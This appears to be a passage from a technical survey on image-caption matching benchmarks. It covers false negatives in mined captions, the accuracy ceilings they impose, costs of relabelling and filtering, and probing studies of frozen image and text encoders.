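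These figures include both "100% YES" and "Partially YES", which is a loose standard for entailment. For the tennis photograph, workers accepted one caption describing a man in a white shirt, another a man in a blue shirt and another a man in a maroon shirt, which can hardly all be right. In the first round, workers who chose one of the two middle answers also said what was wrong. In 47% of cases the caption misdescribed an object, most often its number or colour, and in 30% it mentioned something that wasn't there. Only the remaining complaints, about missing main objects (18%) and grammar (5%), are compatible with the caption being true.

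Chun and colleagues also break the answers down by rank, and the table gives the percentage of CLIP's candidates that workers accepted at each rank. The candidates include COCO's own matches, so these percentages overstate how many candidates marked as wrong are mislabelled, especially at rank 1.

| Rank in CLIP's list | Accepted without reservation | Accepted fully or partially |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 84.0 |
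| 2 | 35.3 | 73.8 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| 5 | 28.4 | 68.2 |

The earlier dataset, *Crisscrossed Captions* (Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues, 2020), has 267,095 pairs from COCO, each with five human ratings on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). To get pairs with a wide range of similarity, Parekh and colleagues paired photographs that had similar captions and paired captions whose photographs looked similar. If raters found two items alike, the researchers paired the caption of one photograph with the other photograph and had people rate that pair too.

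This method found far fewer missing matches. Counting ratings of 3 or more as matches, Chun and colleagues found 35,585 image-caption matches in total, compared with COCO's original 25,000. They also found that the added matches did not change how 25 models ranked by their first search result. They attribute this to the selection, which relied on text similarity and never searched for captions that fit an image. A high similarity rating also doesn't guarantee that a caption is true of the image. Yan and colleagues point to a highly rated pair in which the caption describes a couple of birds walking on sand but the photograph shows a single seagull.

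The study by Yan and colleagues comes closest to the binary entailment task. For each photograph, they randomly picked one of the top 30 captions retrieved by ALBEF, an image-text matching model. Seven graduate students then decided whether the caption clearly described the photograph and followed from the photograph's own captions. Of 1,000 COCO pairs, which included some random pairs added for variety, 307 passed, compared with 699 of 1,000 pairs from Flickr30k. The higher Flickr30k figure is odd, because that test set has a fifth as many captions and should offer fewer accidental matches. The difference may come from how the pairs were sampled. The COCO figure gives a working estimate of 0.3 for the share of mined captions that are true, though the share could well be higher for the single nearest caption.

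Before building COCO-BISON, Hu and colleagues showed people 376 photographs that a search system called SCAN had wrongly retrieved according to COCO's labels. People judged 211 of them (56.1%) to be good matches for the caption. Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, did the same at Google DeepMind with a stronger model and 500 apparent failures, and a majority of three raters accepted 70.2%. The model's official success rate was 56.3%, so if the sample is representative, only about 13% of its searches really failed (0.437 × 0.298). In some of the cases the raters rejected, the official caption was itself wrong and fitted no photograph in the set.

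The rise from 56% to 70% is expected as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real errors while the labelling errors remain. The comparison is rough, though, because the two systems and test conditions differed. On SVO-Probes, too, Beňová and colleagues found that about half or more of the items in the models' top-ten lists were correct.

SNLI-VE's neutral labels also needed checking, because people had assigned them without seeing the photographs. For *e-SNLI-VE* (2020), Do, Camburu and colleagues collected three new judgments for every neutral pair in the validation and test sets, this time with the photograph in view. About 62% stayed neutral, 21% became contradictions and 17% became entailments. An updated version, *e-ViL* (2021), reports that 39% of the neutral labels changed, and *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) still cites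 that error rate as the dataset's main flaw. In a yes/no task, only the 17% that became entailments are mislabelled. Neutral pairs are half of the negatives, so roughly 8.5% of negatives are mislabelled.

### What a perfect judge would score

Let f be the share of negatives that are in fact true of their photographs, and let the test have equal numbers of positives and negatives. A perfect judge accepts all the positives and rejects all the false captions, but also accepts the mislabelled negatives, which the answer key counts as errors. The judge's score is

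½ + ½(1 − f) = 1 − f/2.

The accuracy ceiling is 85% when f, the share of captions marked as wrong that are actually true, is 0.3. It would be about 96% with SNLI-VE's 8.5%, and it is nearly 100% with random COCO negatives. Forced choice has the same ceiling, because a judge who finds both captions true has to guess and gets half of those items wrong on average. The strict rule requires the right answer to both captions of a photograph, which lowers the ceiling to 1 − f, or 70% when f = 0.3.

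Now take a model that accepts true captions at rate a and rejects false ones at rate b. It also accepts the mislabelled negatives at rate a, since they are true, and so gets credit for only 1 − a of them. Its measured accuracy is

½a + ½[(1 − f)b + f(1 − a)] = (1 − f)(a + b)/2 + f/2.

With a = b = 0.9 and f = 0.3, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. Mislabelling shrinks every difference in balanced accuracy by the factor 1 − f, so a real gap of 10 points between two models becomes 7. A tester who knows f can correct for this by subtracting f/2 from the measured balanced accuracy and dividing the result by 1 − f.

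This formula ranks models in the same order as balanced accuracy, but that order can differ from the ranking by number of items judged correctly. Per 100 photographs, the test has 130 true captions and 70 false ones. A lenient model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.7 judges 166 of the 200 correctly and scores 71% under the formula. A strict model with a = 0.7 and b = 1 judges 161 correctly and scores 74.5%.

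The strict model's better balanced accuracy may not justify ranking it first, because the formula makes the doubtful assumption that a model accepts mislabelled negatives as readily as positives. Someone wrote the positive for this photograph, whereas the mislabelled caption may mention only a small part of it. A dual encoder with a fixed threshold could easily accept "A woman is cutting a cake at a table" and reject "A person is holding a knife next to a cake". Let c be the rate at which a model accepts mislabelled negatives. In the following invented example, f is again 0.3.

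| | Accepts positives (a) | Rejects false captions (b) | Accepts mislabelled negatives (c) | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Better model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Worse model | 90% | 80% | 50% | 80.5% |

The worse model scores 2.5 points higher although it is no better than the other at anything. So 1 − f/2 is the highest accuracy a model can reach by judging captions correctly, and a model can exceed it by learning which captions the answer key marks as wrong. If f = 0.3, that limit is 85%, so a model that scores 92% has probably learned something about how the test was built.

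Correcting the labels seems to change which models score best, though the evidence is mixed. Chun and colleagues compared COCO's usual measure, how often the first result is the official one, with a measure on their corrected labels that credits all the correct items near the top. The largest CLIP model they tested beat PCME, a smaller model trained on COCO, by 64.8% to 61.7% on the first measure but lost by 28.0% to 37.1% on the second. Some of that reversal comes from the change of measure, and PCME may have benefited from being one of the five models that proposed candidates for relabelling.

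Yan and colleagues retrained UNITER with the extra true captions as weak positives. In a check of only 50 photographs, people judged 76.4% of its top-ten captions to fit, up from 73.1%, while its official caption-retrieval score on Flickr30k fell by a point. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected COCO's object labels in a yes/no benchmark and reports notable shifts in model rankings. In image classification, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that smaller models tended to overtake larger ones on the items with corrected labels, possibly because the larger ones had fitted the errors.

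Correcting labels doesn't always change results much. The model that Do and colleagues retested scored 73.0% on the old SNLI-VE labels and 73.2% on the new ones. The five retrieval systems that Hu and colleagues tested ranked in nearly the same order on their human-checked pairs as on COCO's uncorrected labels.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedy that takes the least work is to estimate f, the share of mined negatives that are actually true, without changing the test. A person reads 200 of the mined negatives with their photographs and counts the true ones. If 60 are true, f is 0.3, plus or minus about 0.06, which puts the ceiling between roughly 82% and 88%. This is enough to keep a tester from mistaking 80% for a poor result, but it doesn't identify the mislabelled items outside the sample, and correcting a model's score still requires assuming that c equals a.

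Having people check every negative is affordable for a test set. Chun and colleagues estimated that checking 750,000 pairs would cost almost $60,000, or 8 cents a pair. At that rate, three judgments on each of 5,000 mined negatives would cost about $1,200. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity-Aware and High-Order Relation Learning for Multi-Grained Image-Text Matching*, note that *ECCV Caption* corrects only COCO's test set and call a full correction of larger training sets impractical. A probe trained on mined negatives will therefore learn from the wrong labels that remain.

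Human relabelling also leaves errors. Do and colleagues rechecked 150 of their relabelled pairs and disagreed with 18 of the new labels, or 12%, down from 31% before relabelling. They attributed 6 to careless workers and 12 to ambiguous pairs. People disagreed over emotions ("sad woman"), taste ("the sign is ugly") and words like "crowded". People also see only the matches that models propose. When Chun and colleagues kept only the matches from one model's lists, that model scored best or tied for best. CLIP's score for finding images ranged from 43% to 53% depending on which model's lists they used, and was 64% with all five.

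Dropping the top-ranked captions is easy, but many of the captions just below them are also true. Yan and colleagues report that 63.9% of ALBEF's top ten captions and 44.1% of its top thirty fit the photograph, as judged mostly by an entailment classifier they had trained. That is 6.4 captions out of ten and 13.2 out of thirty, which leaves 6.8 among the twenty captions ranked 11 to 30. About a third of the captions in that band are therefore true, even though the photograph's own captions mostly rank higher. The same calculation gives 18% for UNITER, but a weaker model also puts more irrelevant captions in the band. The averages include Flickr30k, so COCO's share may be lower. A builder who skips the first ten captions should still have people check a sample of the captions that follow.

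Requiring several judges to agree makes the "no" label much more reliable but leaves fewer items. Beňová and colleagues report that, on SVO-Probes, three annotators unanimously answered "no" for only 51 to 64% of the negatives that had passed a majority vote. Do and colleagues used a milder rule and dropped a pair only if three workers gave three different labels, which removed about 5% of the neutral pairs.

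A text-only filter can test each candidate against all five of the photograph's captions. Using all five helps because, as Parekh and colleagues found, captions of the same photograph are often not paraphrases. One worker describes a living room with black furniture and a colourful rug, and another describes the dog on the sofa. *e-ViL* applied this idea to SNLI-VE's training set, which nobody had relabelled. A language-inference model compared each hypothesis with each of the five captions, and the researchers removed a neutral pair if its five entailment scores or its five contradiction scores added up to more than 2. The share of wrong neutral labels fell from 39% to 24% on a sample the researchers had judged by hand, but only to 30% on the larger relabelled validation set.

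A model that can see the photograph can also judge the captions. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes using a multimodal language model as judge for image searches, partly because existing labels contain many false negatives. The reliability of the labels depends on the judge. OpenAI's o3 agreed fairly well with an expert on COCO pairs but missed a third of the true matches. In text search, *ARHN* (2026) reports much weaker agreement with people for three open Qwen3 models that relabelled hard negatives, with a kappa of 0.31 for the smallest and 0.37 for the largest. Using a model as judge also brings back the circularity of mining with image-caption scores, because the models being tested then score higher for agreeing with the judge.

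The table makes a rough comparison using the published precision and recall of three automatic judges. It starts from f = 0.3 and assumes that each judge would perform on mined captions as it did in its own evaluation.

| Automatic judge | Mislabelled negatives it misses | False captions it discards by mistake | f after filtering | Ceiling after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment from the photograph's captions alone (Yan and colleagues) | 9% | 50% | 7% | 96% |
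| Entailment from captions and photograph (Yan and colleagues) | 26% | 19% | 12% | 94% |
| o3 with the photograph (Beňová and colleagues) | 35% | 4% | 14% | 93% |

The caption-only filter gives the cleanest labels but discards half of the good negatives, which are unlikely to be a random half. A filter is uncertain about captions that are nearly true, and those best test whether a system has understood the whole scene. Yan and colleagues list counting mistakes, such as confusing "man" with "men", among their classifier's typical errors. A filter with that weakness would discard captions that are wrong only in number.

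The filter raises the highest achievable score, but it can also make the test much easier to pass without understanding actions or relations. In an invented example, 40% of the false captions are hard, meaning that they differ from the photograph in something other than its objects, and the filter discards 80% of these and 30% of the rest. It discards half of the false captions overall, as in the first row of the table, and the share of hard ones falls from 40% to 16%. A system that can only list objects would score 92% on the filtered test, up from 80% on a correctly labelled test without the filter. Keeping only unanimous human verdicts causes the same problem, because people also disagree most about borderline scenes, such as a woman lifting a slice with the knife she has just used to cut it.

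Test builders can avoid some of this loss by keeping the doubtful pairs as a separate set and reporting both scores. If a model does much worse on the doubtful pairs than on the unanimous ones, rechecking those pairs will show whether the model or the label is wrong. The method of Hu and colleagues can also keep difficult pairs of photographs, because annotators could choose whichever of the five captions told the two apart. But annotators looking for a clear difference will tend to pick the most obvious one, so this method probably makes the test somewhat easier too.

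## Probes of frozen image and text representations

A model may accept a false caption because its vectors don't encode the relevant detail, such as whether a woman is cutting a cake or serving it, or because they encode it in a form that the model's score doesn't use. Changing the negatives can't distinguish these two causes, because every result still depends on that score.

A model can fail an image-text matching test because its representations lack the needed information or because its way of comparing them doesn't use that information. To distinguish these cases, researchers freeze the encoders and replace the comparison. Let v be the image vector and t the caption vector. The model compares them with a function s(v, t), such as the cosine, and a low score on the test is evidence only about s. Probing means searching for another function g(v, t) that correctly predicts whether the image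 and caption match. If one exists, the representations contain the answer, whether or not the model uses it. A successful search is stronger evidence when g is tightly restricted, since a flexible probe can also learn random labels.

Several of these studies use encoders that were not trained to match images with text. A common choice is DINOv2, an image encoder Meta trained on 142 million images without captions, paired with a text encoder trained only on text.

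### Comparing the geometry of two spaces

The dimensions of a DINOv2 vector do not correspond to those of a sentence vector, so a cosine between the two vectors is meaningless. But the similarities inside each space can be compared. If two photographs of cakes are close together in the image space, their captions should be close in the text space.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures this for a set of N image-caption pairs. Let K be the N × N table of similarities between the images, and L the same table for the captions, in the same order. Subtract the row and column averages from both tables, and call the results K̄ and L̄. Then

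CKA = Σ K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σ L̄ᵢⱼ²),

which is in effect the correlation between the two tables.

*Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) computed CKA between DINOv2 and a sentence encoder on 5,000 COCO image-caption pairs. CKA was 0.72 when each image was paired with its own caption. The researchers then shuffled a share of the pairs.

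| Share of pairs shuffled | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The decline closely follows 0.72 × (1 − x)², where x is the share of captions shuffled. This is expected, because the similarity between two items still agrees across the tables only if both items keep their own captions.

Because CKA is highest when captions and images are correctly paired, searching for the order that maximizes it can match captions to images. Maniparambil and colleagues took 500 COCO photographs with shuffled captions and another 320 pairs whose matches were known. Without training any weights, they matched 66.0% of the captions to the right image using DINOv2 image vectors, compared with 0.2% by chance. Linear regression from image vectors to text vectors, fitted on the known pairs, reached 45.1%. CLIP reached 97.1% using cosine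 similarity.

The wrong captions belong to other photographs drawn at random, so they are random negatives. The method also assigns each caption to only one photograph, so every easy match removes a wrong option for the harder ones. The 66% therefore doesn't translate into accuracy on separate yes/no decisions. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 500 photographs chosen to resemble each other.

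Yoon, Yue and Kim (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, tested whether such measures also react to subtly wrong captions. They used SugarCrepe, whose negatives are edited rather than mined, and four measures:

- CCA finds one direction in each space such that the two sets of values correlate as strongly as possible, and reports that correlation.
- SVCCA first reduces each space to its ten strongest directions, then averages the correlations it finds.
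- CKA is the measure above.
- CKNNA is CKA restricted to pairs of items that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both spaces.

The table gives the results for the language model Llama 3.2 and DINOv2, where the edited captions have one object, attribute or relation replaced.

| Measure | True captions | Unrelated material | Edited captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| SVCCA | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
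| CKA | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| CKNNA | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

All four measures separated unrelated material from true captions for every pair of models. None reliably separated edited captions from true ones. CKNNA came closest, falling slightly for three of the four model pairs when a word was replaced, but it hardly changed when the edit added a detail. For Gemma 2 and DINOv2, CKA was slightly higher with edited captions than with true ones for all three types of edit.

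The "unrelated" condition is also easier than a random negative, because Yoon and colleagues used images of white noise or sentences from *The Great Gatsby* instead of captions of other photographs.

The measures fail on edited captions because they compare a whole set at once and don't test whether each caption fits its photograph. If an edit turns the white cake into a chocolate cake, the caption is still close to the other captions about cakes, and the table L hardly changes. Replacing each caption with its nearest neighbour from another photograph would probably leave much of the table intact, so these measures should be poor at detecting mined negatives too, but the study didn't test this.

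Yoon and colleagues then built JAM (Joint Autoencoder Modulator), a pair of small networks trained on top of the frozen vectors to bring matching images and captions together. They used a few hundred to a thousand image-text pairs and varied the wrong captions used in training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the system ranked the true caption above the edited one, for Gemma 2 and DINOv2. Random guessing would score 50%.

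| Wrong captions used in training | Detail replaced | Detail added | Details swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| those of other images in the batch | 65.1 | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| the same, plus edited captions | 86.3 | 96.9 | 74.5 |
| the same, plus edited captions, with the new Spread loss | 88.0 | 95.7 | 80.2 |
| none (CLIP as released) | 81.1 | 77.6 | 64.7 |

Two unrelated encoders hold enough information to tell most edited captions from true ones, but a network trained with other images' captions as negatives makes little use of it. Part of the improvement from training on edited captions may come from their wording. Adding a detail makes a caption longer, and a network trained on such captions could learn to score them all lower, whatever the photograph shows. This makes the jump from 58.3% to 96.9% on added details look suspicious. A text-only baseline trained on the same captions would show how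 much of the jump depends on the image.

### Training on sentences and testing on photographs

A probe trained only on text avoids some of these doubts. Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022) trained an entailment classifier this way in *I can't believe there's no images!*, using their method, CLOSE.

1. CLIP's frozen text encoder turns the premise sentence into a vector.
2. The researchers add random noise to the vector during training.
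3. A language model receives the vector together with the words of the hypothesis, and learns to output entailment, neutral or contradiction.
4. At test time, CLIP's frozen image encoder supplies the vector of a photograph in place of the premise.

The classifier trained on SNLI's sentence pairs scored 75.9% on the photographs of SNLI-VE, less than two points below the same system trained on photographs, which scored 77.7%. Without the noise, the text-trained system scored 68.2%.

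This worked despite CLIP's modality gap. On COCO, Gu and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.26 between an image and its own caption, and 0.35 between two unrelated captions. Much of this gap is a constant shift, which had little effect on accuracy. Shifting all the training vectors by a single random vector of the same magnitude lowered validation accuracy only from 75.9% to 74.2%.

A classifier that is trained on text and works on images is stronger evidence of a shared code than an ordinary probe. Suppose the third number in a text vector is positive for "cutting" and negative for "serving", while image vectors encode the same difference in their seventh number. A probe trained on images will use the seventh number and separate the two actions perfectly. A classifier trained on text will use the third number, so on images it will do no better than guessing. It can succeed on images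 only if image and text vectors encode the difference in the same place and with the same sign. It also can't exploit accidental patterns in labelled images, because it wasn't trained on any.

A failed transfer doesn't show that the image vectors lack the information, since they may hold it in another place, as in the example. When transfer succeeds, the classifier may still not understand whole scenes, because much of SNLI-VE may be solvable from objects alone. The classifier in CLOSE also reads the hypothesis as text in both training and testing, so any clue in its wording transfers perfectly. OpenAI trained CLIP's encoders to agree on matching images and captions, so some shared representation was to be expected.

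Crowd workers wrote the false hypotheses in SNLI, so they are neither random nor mined. CLOSE is untested against mined COCO captions, and the noise may hurt it there by teaching the classifier to ignore small differences between vectors.

### Joining separately trained encoders

Two papers from late 2026 attempted a similar transfer between encoders that were not trained together. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the conjecture that models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same representation as they grow. The proof is for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give two views of the same thing similar vectors while keeping the vectors of the whole dataset spread out.

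The proof treats a photograph and its caption as two representations of the same scene. The training loss depends only on which scenes count as views of each other and on how the vectors are distributed. If the same scenes count as related for an image encoder and a text encoder, both minimize the same loss. When that loss has only one solution up to rotation, the two encoders learn the same vectors up to rotation, and a modest number of matched pairs is enough to find the rotation. Real captions describe only part of a photograph, so the theorem holds only approximately. The paper also bounds the error when different scenes count as related for the two encoders.

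Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder on the texts of 940 million web images, without the images, using different descriptions of the same image as its two views. They then used 30,000 Flickr30k pairs to fit a single rotation from DINOv2's image vectors to the text vectors. The system ranked the right caption first among 1,000 for 47.8% of Flickr30k test photographs. A next-word predictor of the same size, trained on the same texts, reached 33.5%, and CLIP's text encoder, joined to DINOv2 in the same way, reached 48.9%.

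The same approach can also generate captions. A language model was trained, without images, to reconstruct captions from their text vectors. At test time it received the rotated vector of a photograph instead. The table compares CIDEr scores for the rotation and two more flexible maps fitted on the same Flickr30k pairs. CIDEr measures how closely the phrases in a generated caption match those in human captions, giving more weight to rarer phrases. Scores are multiplied by 100, as is usual.

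| Map from image vectors to text vectors | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| rotation | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| any linear map | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| two-layer network | 49.8 | 58.5 |

The unrestricted linear map did slightly better than the rotation on Flickr30k, which supplied its training pairs, and much worse on COCO. A rotation preserves the distances within a space, so its success on new images is good evidence that the two spaces already had a similar structure. The more flexible maps partly fitted features specific to Flickr30k. The same trade-off applies to any probe trained on frozen vectors, since a more flexible probe can fit its training data better but gives weaker evidence about the structure the vectors already had.

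In one example from Balestriero and LeCun, the system captions a COCO photograph "A woman cutting a cake at a table." The human caption says only that a woman is standing over a sheet cake. The system may have detected the cutting in the photograph, or it may have recognised a woman, a cake and a table and added the most likely action. Captioning doesn't show which it did, but testing the system on a mined negative about serving cake could.

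The image and text encoders can also be aligned without any image-caption pairs, using only the shapes of the two sets of vectors. On 40,504 COCO pairs, an average of 1.8% of captions were then closer to a photograph than its own caption, where chance is 50%. That is about 730 captions per photograph. Some are surely true of the photograph, and the rest are the hard negatives that mining is meant to find.

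After the rotation, the average cosine between a photograph and its caption is only about 0.3, which leaves a small margin between similar captions. In the running example, the invented similarity between the "cutting" and "serving" captions was 0.83. If the rest of the image vector is unrelated to either caption, the "serving" caption scores 0.3 × 0.83 ≈ 0.25, so the true caption leads it by 0.05, compared with 0.29 for the giraffe caption. All the retrieval results in the paper use the captions of other test photographs, so they measure performance on random negatives, not mined ones.

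The text side was also not fully independent of images, because a captioner that uses CLIP as its image encoder wrote most of the training texts. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) removed this link with a method called Platonic Reasoning. For each of ten million Wikipedia sentences, a language model wrote two descriptions of an imagined photograph, and the text encoder learned to give the two descriptions similar vectors. With the rotation fitted on Flickr30k pairs, a captioner built on this encoder reached a CIDEr of 66.4 on COCO, compared with 54.9 for an earlier captioner trained without matched pairs. With COCO's own pairs it reached 93.0, and as few as 30 pairs were enough to beat the earlier system. Image-reading language models fine-tuned on the same pairs still scored much higher.

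The November paper also proves that the frozen image encoder limits the text encoder, which can match only the part of an image vector that is predictable from the caption, however many pairs it gets. So if DINOv2 gives cutting and serving the same vector, no map will separate them. The imagined descriptions also fill in unstated details, such as colours, differently each time, so the encoder learns to ignore whatever a sentence leaves open. Balestriero and LeCun warn that this is unsuitable for tasks that need such details. The paper's tests on photographs use retrieval and captioning, again without mined or edited negatives.

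### Reading layer by layer

Transfer can also show where in a network the shared code appears. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) studied three image encoders of about a billion parameters each, all trained on the same data: a CLIP model, a DINO model trained on images alone, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. Image encoders can't take text as input, so the researchers turned words into pictures in many fonts and sizes.

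For 143 kinds of object, they took 50 photographs each and pictures of the object's name. At every layer they trained a simple classifier to name the object from photographs and tested it on the pictures of words, then did the reverse and averaged the two. They report the percentage accuracy gain,

PAG = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. It makes tasks with different numbers of classes comparable: 50% accuracy gives a PAG of about 0.5 with 143 classes, but 0 on a balanced yes/no test.

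In CLIP, the classifiers began to recognise photographs about 40% of the way through the network and written words at about 60%. Transfer between the two rose noticeably only in the last tenth. In DINO and MAE, classifiers recognised both photographs and words well by about two thirds of the way through, but transfer stayed near chance at every layer. A seven-billion-parameter DINO model trained on more data showed measurable transfer.

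This conflicts less with the rotation results than it seems to, because Balestriero and LeCun fitted a map between the two spaces, while Karki and colleagues tested whether a classifier works on both kinds of input without one. DINO and MAE map a picture of the word "horse" and a photograph of a horse to different places in representation space.

Two further experiments used handmade alternatives that were harder than random ones, though still only words and short phrases. For 90 object names, the researchers compared the right word with another that differs by one letter, such as "horse" with "house". Only CLIP gave the right word a clearly higher cosine, and only in its deepest layers. They also made simple scenes of fruit and had the encoders match them with phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana". CLIP was well above chance in its deepest layers but still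 often wrong. It did best on number, then size, and worst on direction. Whether transfer in CLIP's last layers extends to whole captions, or to mined ones, is untested.

The best layer also depends on the kind of model. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) compared language models with versions of the same models trained to read images. They fitted two linear maps that brought the models' vectors for COCO captions close to DINOv2's vectors for the photographs, and checked how often the nearest caption in the batch was the right one. The wrong captions came from other images in the batch, so these negatives were random too. The maps worked best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. The versions that could read images did no better than the plain language models, although both did far better than a control with random weights. Probing only the last layer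 of such a model may therefore underestimate what it represents.

### Information that the model's own answer misses

In CLIP-type models, the gap between a representation and its readout is clearest for left and right. *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested captions that differ only in direction, such as one that puts a knife to the left of a cake and one that puts it to the right. CLIP's cosine similarity performs near chance on such pairs, which researchers had mostly blamed on CLIP's training.

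Li and colleagues prove that some scoring rules must fail here, however good the features are. A score that ignores word order can't separate "a knife left of a cake" from "a cake left of a knife". Adding distances between objects doesn't help, because distance is the same in both directions. The proof doesn't cover CLIP's own cosine score, since its text encoder is sensitive to word order. CLIP scores the two captions differently, but the difference is unrelated to which one is true.

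Their alternative readout involves no training. An image encoder divides the photograph into patches and produces a vector for each.

1. Compare every patch vector with the vectors of the two object words.
2. Use these similarities as weights to find the average position of each object, c_knife and c_cake.
3. Score the caption by e · (c_knife − c_cake), where e is the direction that the caption names.

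If the knife is 0.3 of the way across the photograph and the cake 0.6, "left of" scores +0.3 and "right of" scores −0.3. To check that the image matters, Li and colleagues repeated every test after replacing each photograph with an unrelated one from the same benchmark. The table shows percent accuracy on COCO photographs, where guessing gives 50%.

| System and readout | Right photograph | Unrelated photograph |
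|---|---|---|
| CLIP, own score | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| CLIP, position readout | 92.3 | 51.7 |
| SigLIP2, own score | 49.0 | 45.1 |
| SigLIP2, position readout | 96.5 | 52.5 |
| BLIP-2, matching head | 58.7 | 50.0 |
| FLAVA, matching head | 54.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, asked in words | 96.2 | 51.1 |

The control matters because a model can score well without using the photograph. On another benchmark, whose captions swap who does what to whom, the multimodal language model LLaVA-1.5 got 93.3% right with the correct photographs and 88.5% with unrelated ones. Most of its score therefore came from how plausible the captions sounded.

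The position readout clearly recovers something that CLIP's score misses, but "the encoder retains direction" overstates the result. The patch vectors only have to indicate which object is where, because the grid gives the patch positions and the researchers supplied the rule that "left" means a smaller horizontal position. The information is therefore in the patch vectors combined with their positions, and the experiment doesn't show that the single vector CLIP uses for its score contains it. The readout also did much worse on a test with four possible relations, where it raised CLIP's accuracy only from 27.0% to 31.6%.

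All the negatives in this experiment are captions edited to reverse a direction. Mined captions usually differ in more than one way, and the position readout has no rule for verbs, so it can't distinguish a woman cutting from a woman serving. The result is therefore untested on verb errors, the most common kind in mined captions.

Multimodal language models can also give wrong answers when their vectors contain the right one. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they wanted to know whether the model had failed to represent the right answer or had represented it but not used it.

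One probe takes the vectors for the patches that show the object, at every layer, and passes them through the part of the model that normally ranks possible next words. To test for "yellow", it records how many competing colour words rank below "yellow". A simple classifier then combines these values across layers to judge whether the patches contain evidence of the attribute. A separate probe checks for the object. Together, the two probes scored a true attribute above a false one about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen.

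When the models answered wrongly, the probes still found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's cases and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because a probe makes mistakes, the researchers also derived a lower bound on how often the evidence was present. They added noise to the object, which hides some of the evidence, and measured the rate r at which the probe then found none. The bound assumes that the probe finds no evidence at least as often when the evidence is truly missing. If a share m of the errors lack evidence, the probe must therefore find none in at least m × r of all errors. It found none in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors, and the published bound implies an r of about 69%, so m is at most 0.156 / 0.69, or about 22.5%. At least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors, and by the same reasoning 61.0% of Qwen's, were therefore failures to use evidence that the model had.

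The researchers gave the probe the object's location, an advantage the model lacked, so some of these failures may come from not finding the right object in a crowded photograph. Increasing the model's attention to the object's region corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. That supports the diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. The wrong options were other colours, materials and shapes, not captions, so the percentages don't carry over to mined captions, where a model may have to check several details at once.

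None of these studies compared a model's own predictions with a probe's on the same mined captions. A test on COCO could score each mined pair with the model's cosine or matching head, then train a probe on the same frozen vectors using mined pairs from other photographs. The probe must be able to compare image and caption, which it can't do if it only adds up separate scores for each. If the probe rejects the "serving" caption where the model accepts it, and a text-only classifier trained on the same captions can't, the vectors contain the difference and the model's cosine or matching head fails to use it. If the probe also fails, the vectors may lack the difference, or the probe may be too simple to find it.

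## Altering the caption or removing the image

A text-only classifier is the simplest of several tests that change the input without changing the model. If removing the image barely changes a score, the score came from the wording of the captions. If reordering the words barely changes it, the model wasn't using the structure of the sentence. Changing one detail of a true caption tests whether the model notices that detail. Rewording the caption without changing its meaning tests whether the model responds to the meaning or only to the words.

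### Scores without the photograph

In *EViL-Probe*, Bexte, Horbach and Zesch (2024) converted 55 sets of caption tests into one format that pairs each photograph with two descriptions. To test how often the sentences alone reveal the correct description, they ran the text encoder BERT without the photographs. They hid each word of a sentence in turn, had BERT estimate the probability of the hidden word, and added up the logarithms of these probabilities. They took the sentence with the higher total, in effect the more ordinary one, as BERT's choice. The table compares BERT's accuracy, in percent, with that of seven models from 2019 to 2022 that were given the photographs.

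| False caption | Example of the change | BERT, forced choice without the photograph | Seven models, yes/no with the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| caption of a random photograph | bananas on a stand, an airplane taking off | 50 | 73–98 |
| roles reversed | a woman bites her shoe, a shoe bites a woman | 82 | 50–53 |
| noun changed | an animal in a meadow, a girl in a meadow | 75 | 59–76 |
| verb changed | riding a horse, feeding a horse | 75 | 52–62 |
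| spatial relation changed | bowl on plate, plate on bowl | 70 | 50–52 |
| colour changed | silver sculpture, bright yellow sculpture | 63 | 55–72 |
| number changed | five players, six players | 52 | 51–57 |

Chance is 50% in both of the last two columns, but they aren't directly comparable because BERT chose between two sentences while the other models judged each sentence separately. BERT does so well on reversed roles because a sentence such as "a shoe bites a woman" is implausible even without the picture. Most of the models that saw the picture usually gave both sentences the same answer.

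Bexte and colleagues point out that BERT scores exactly 50% on some test sets by design, because every sentence in them is used both as a match and as a mismatch. On test sets without this balance, a score of 50% doesn't prove that the wording gives no clues to the answer. BERT wasn't trained on these tests and could only judge plausibility, whereas a classifier trained on the captions might find other clues.

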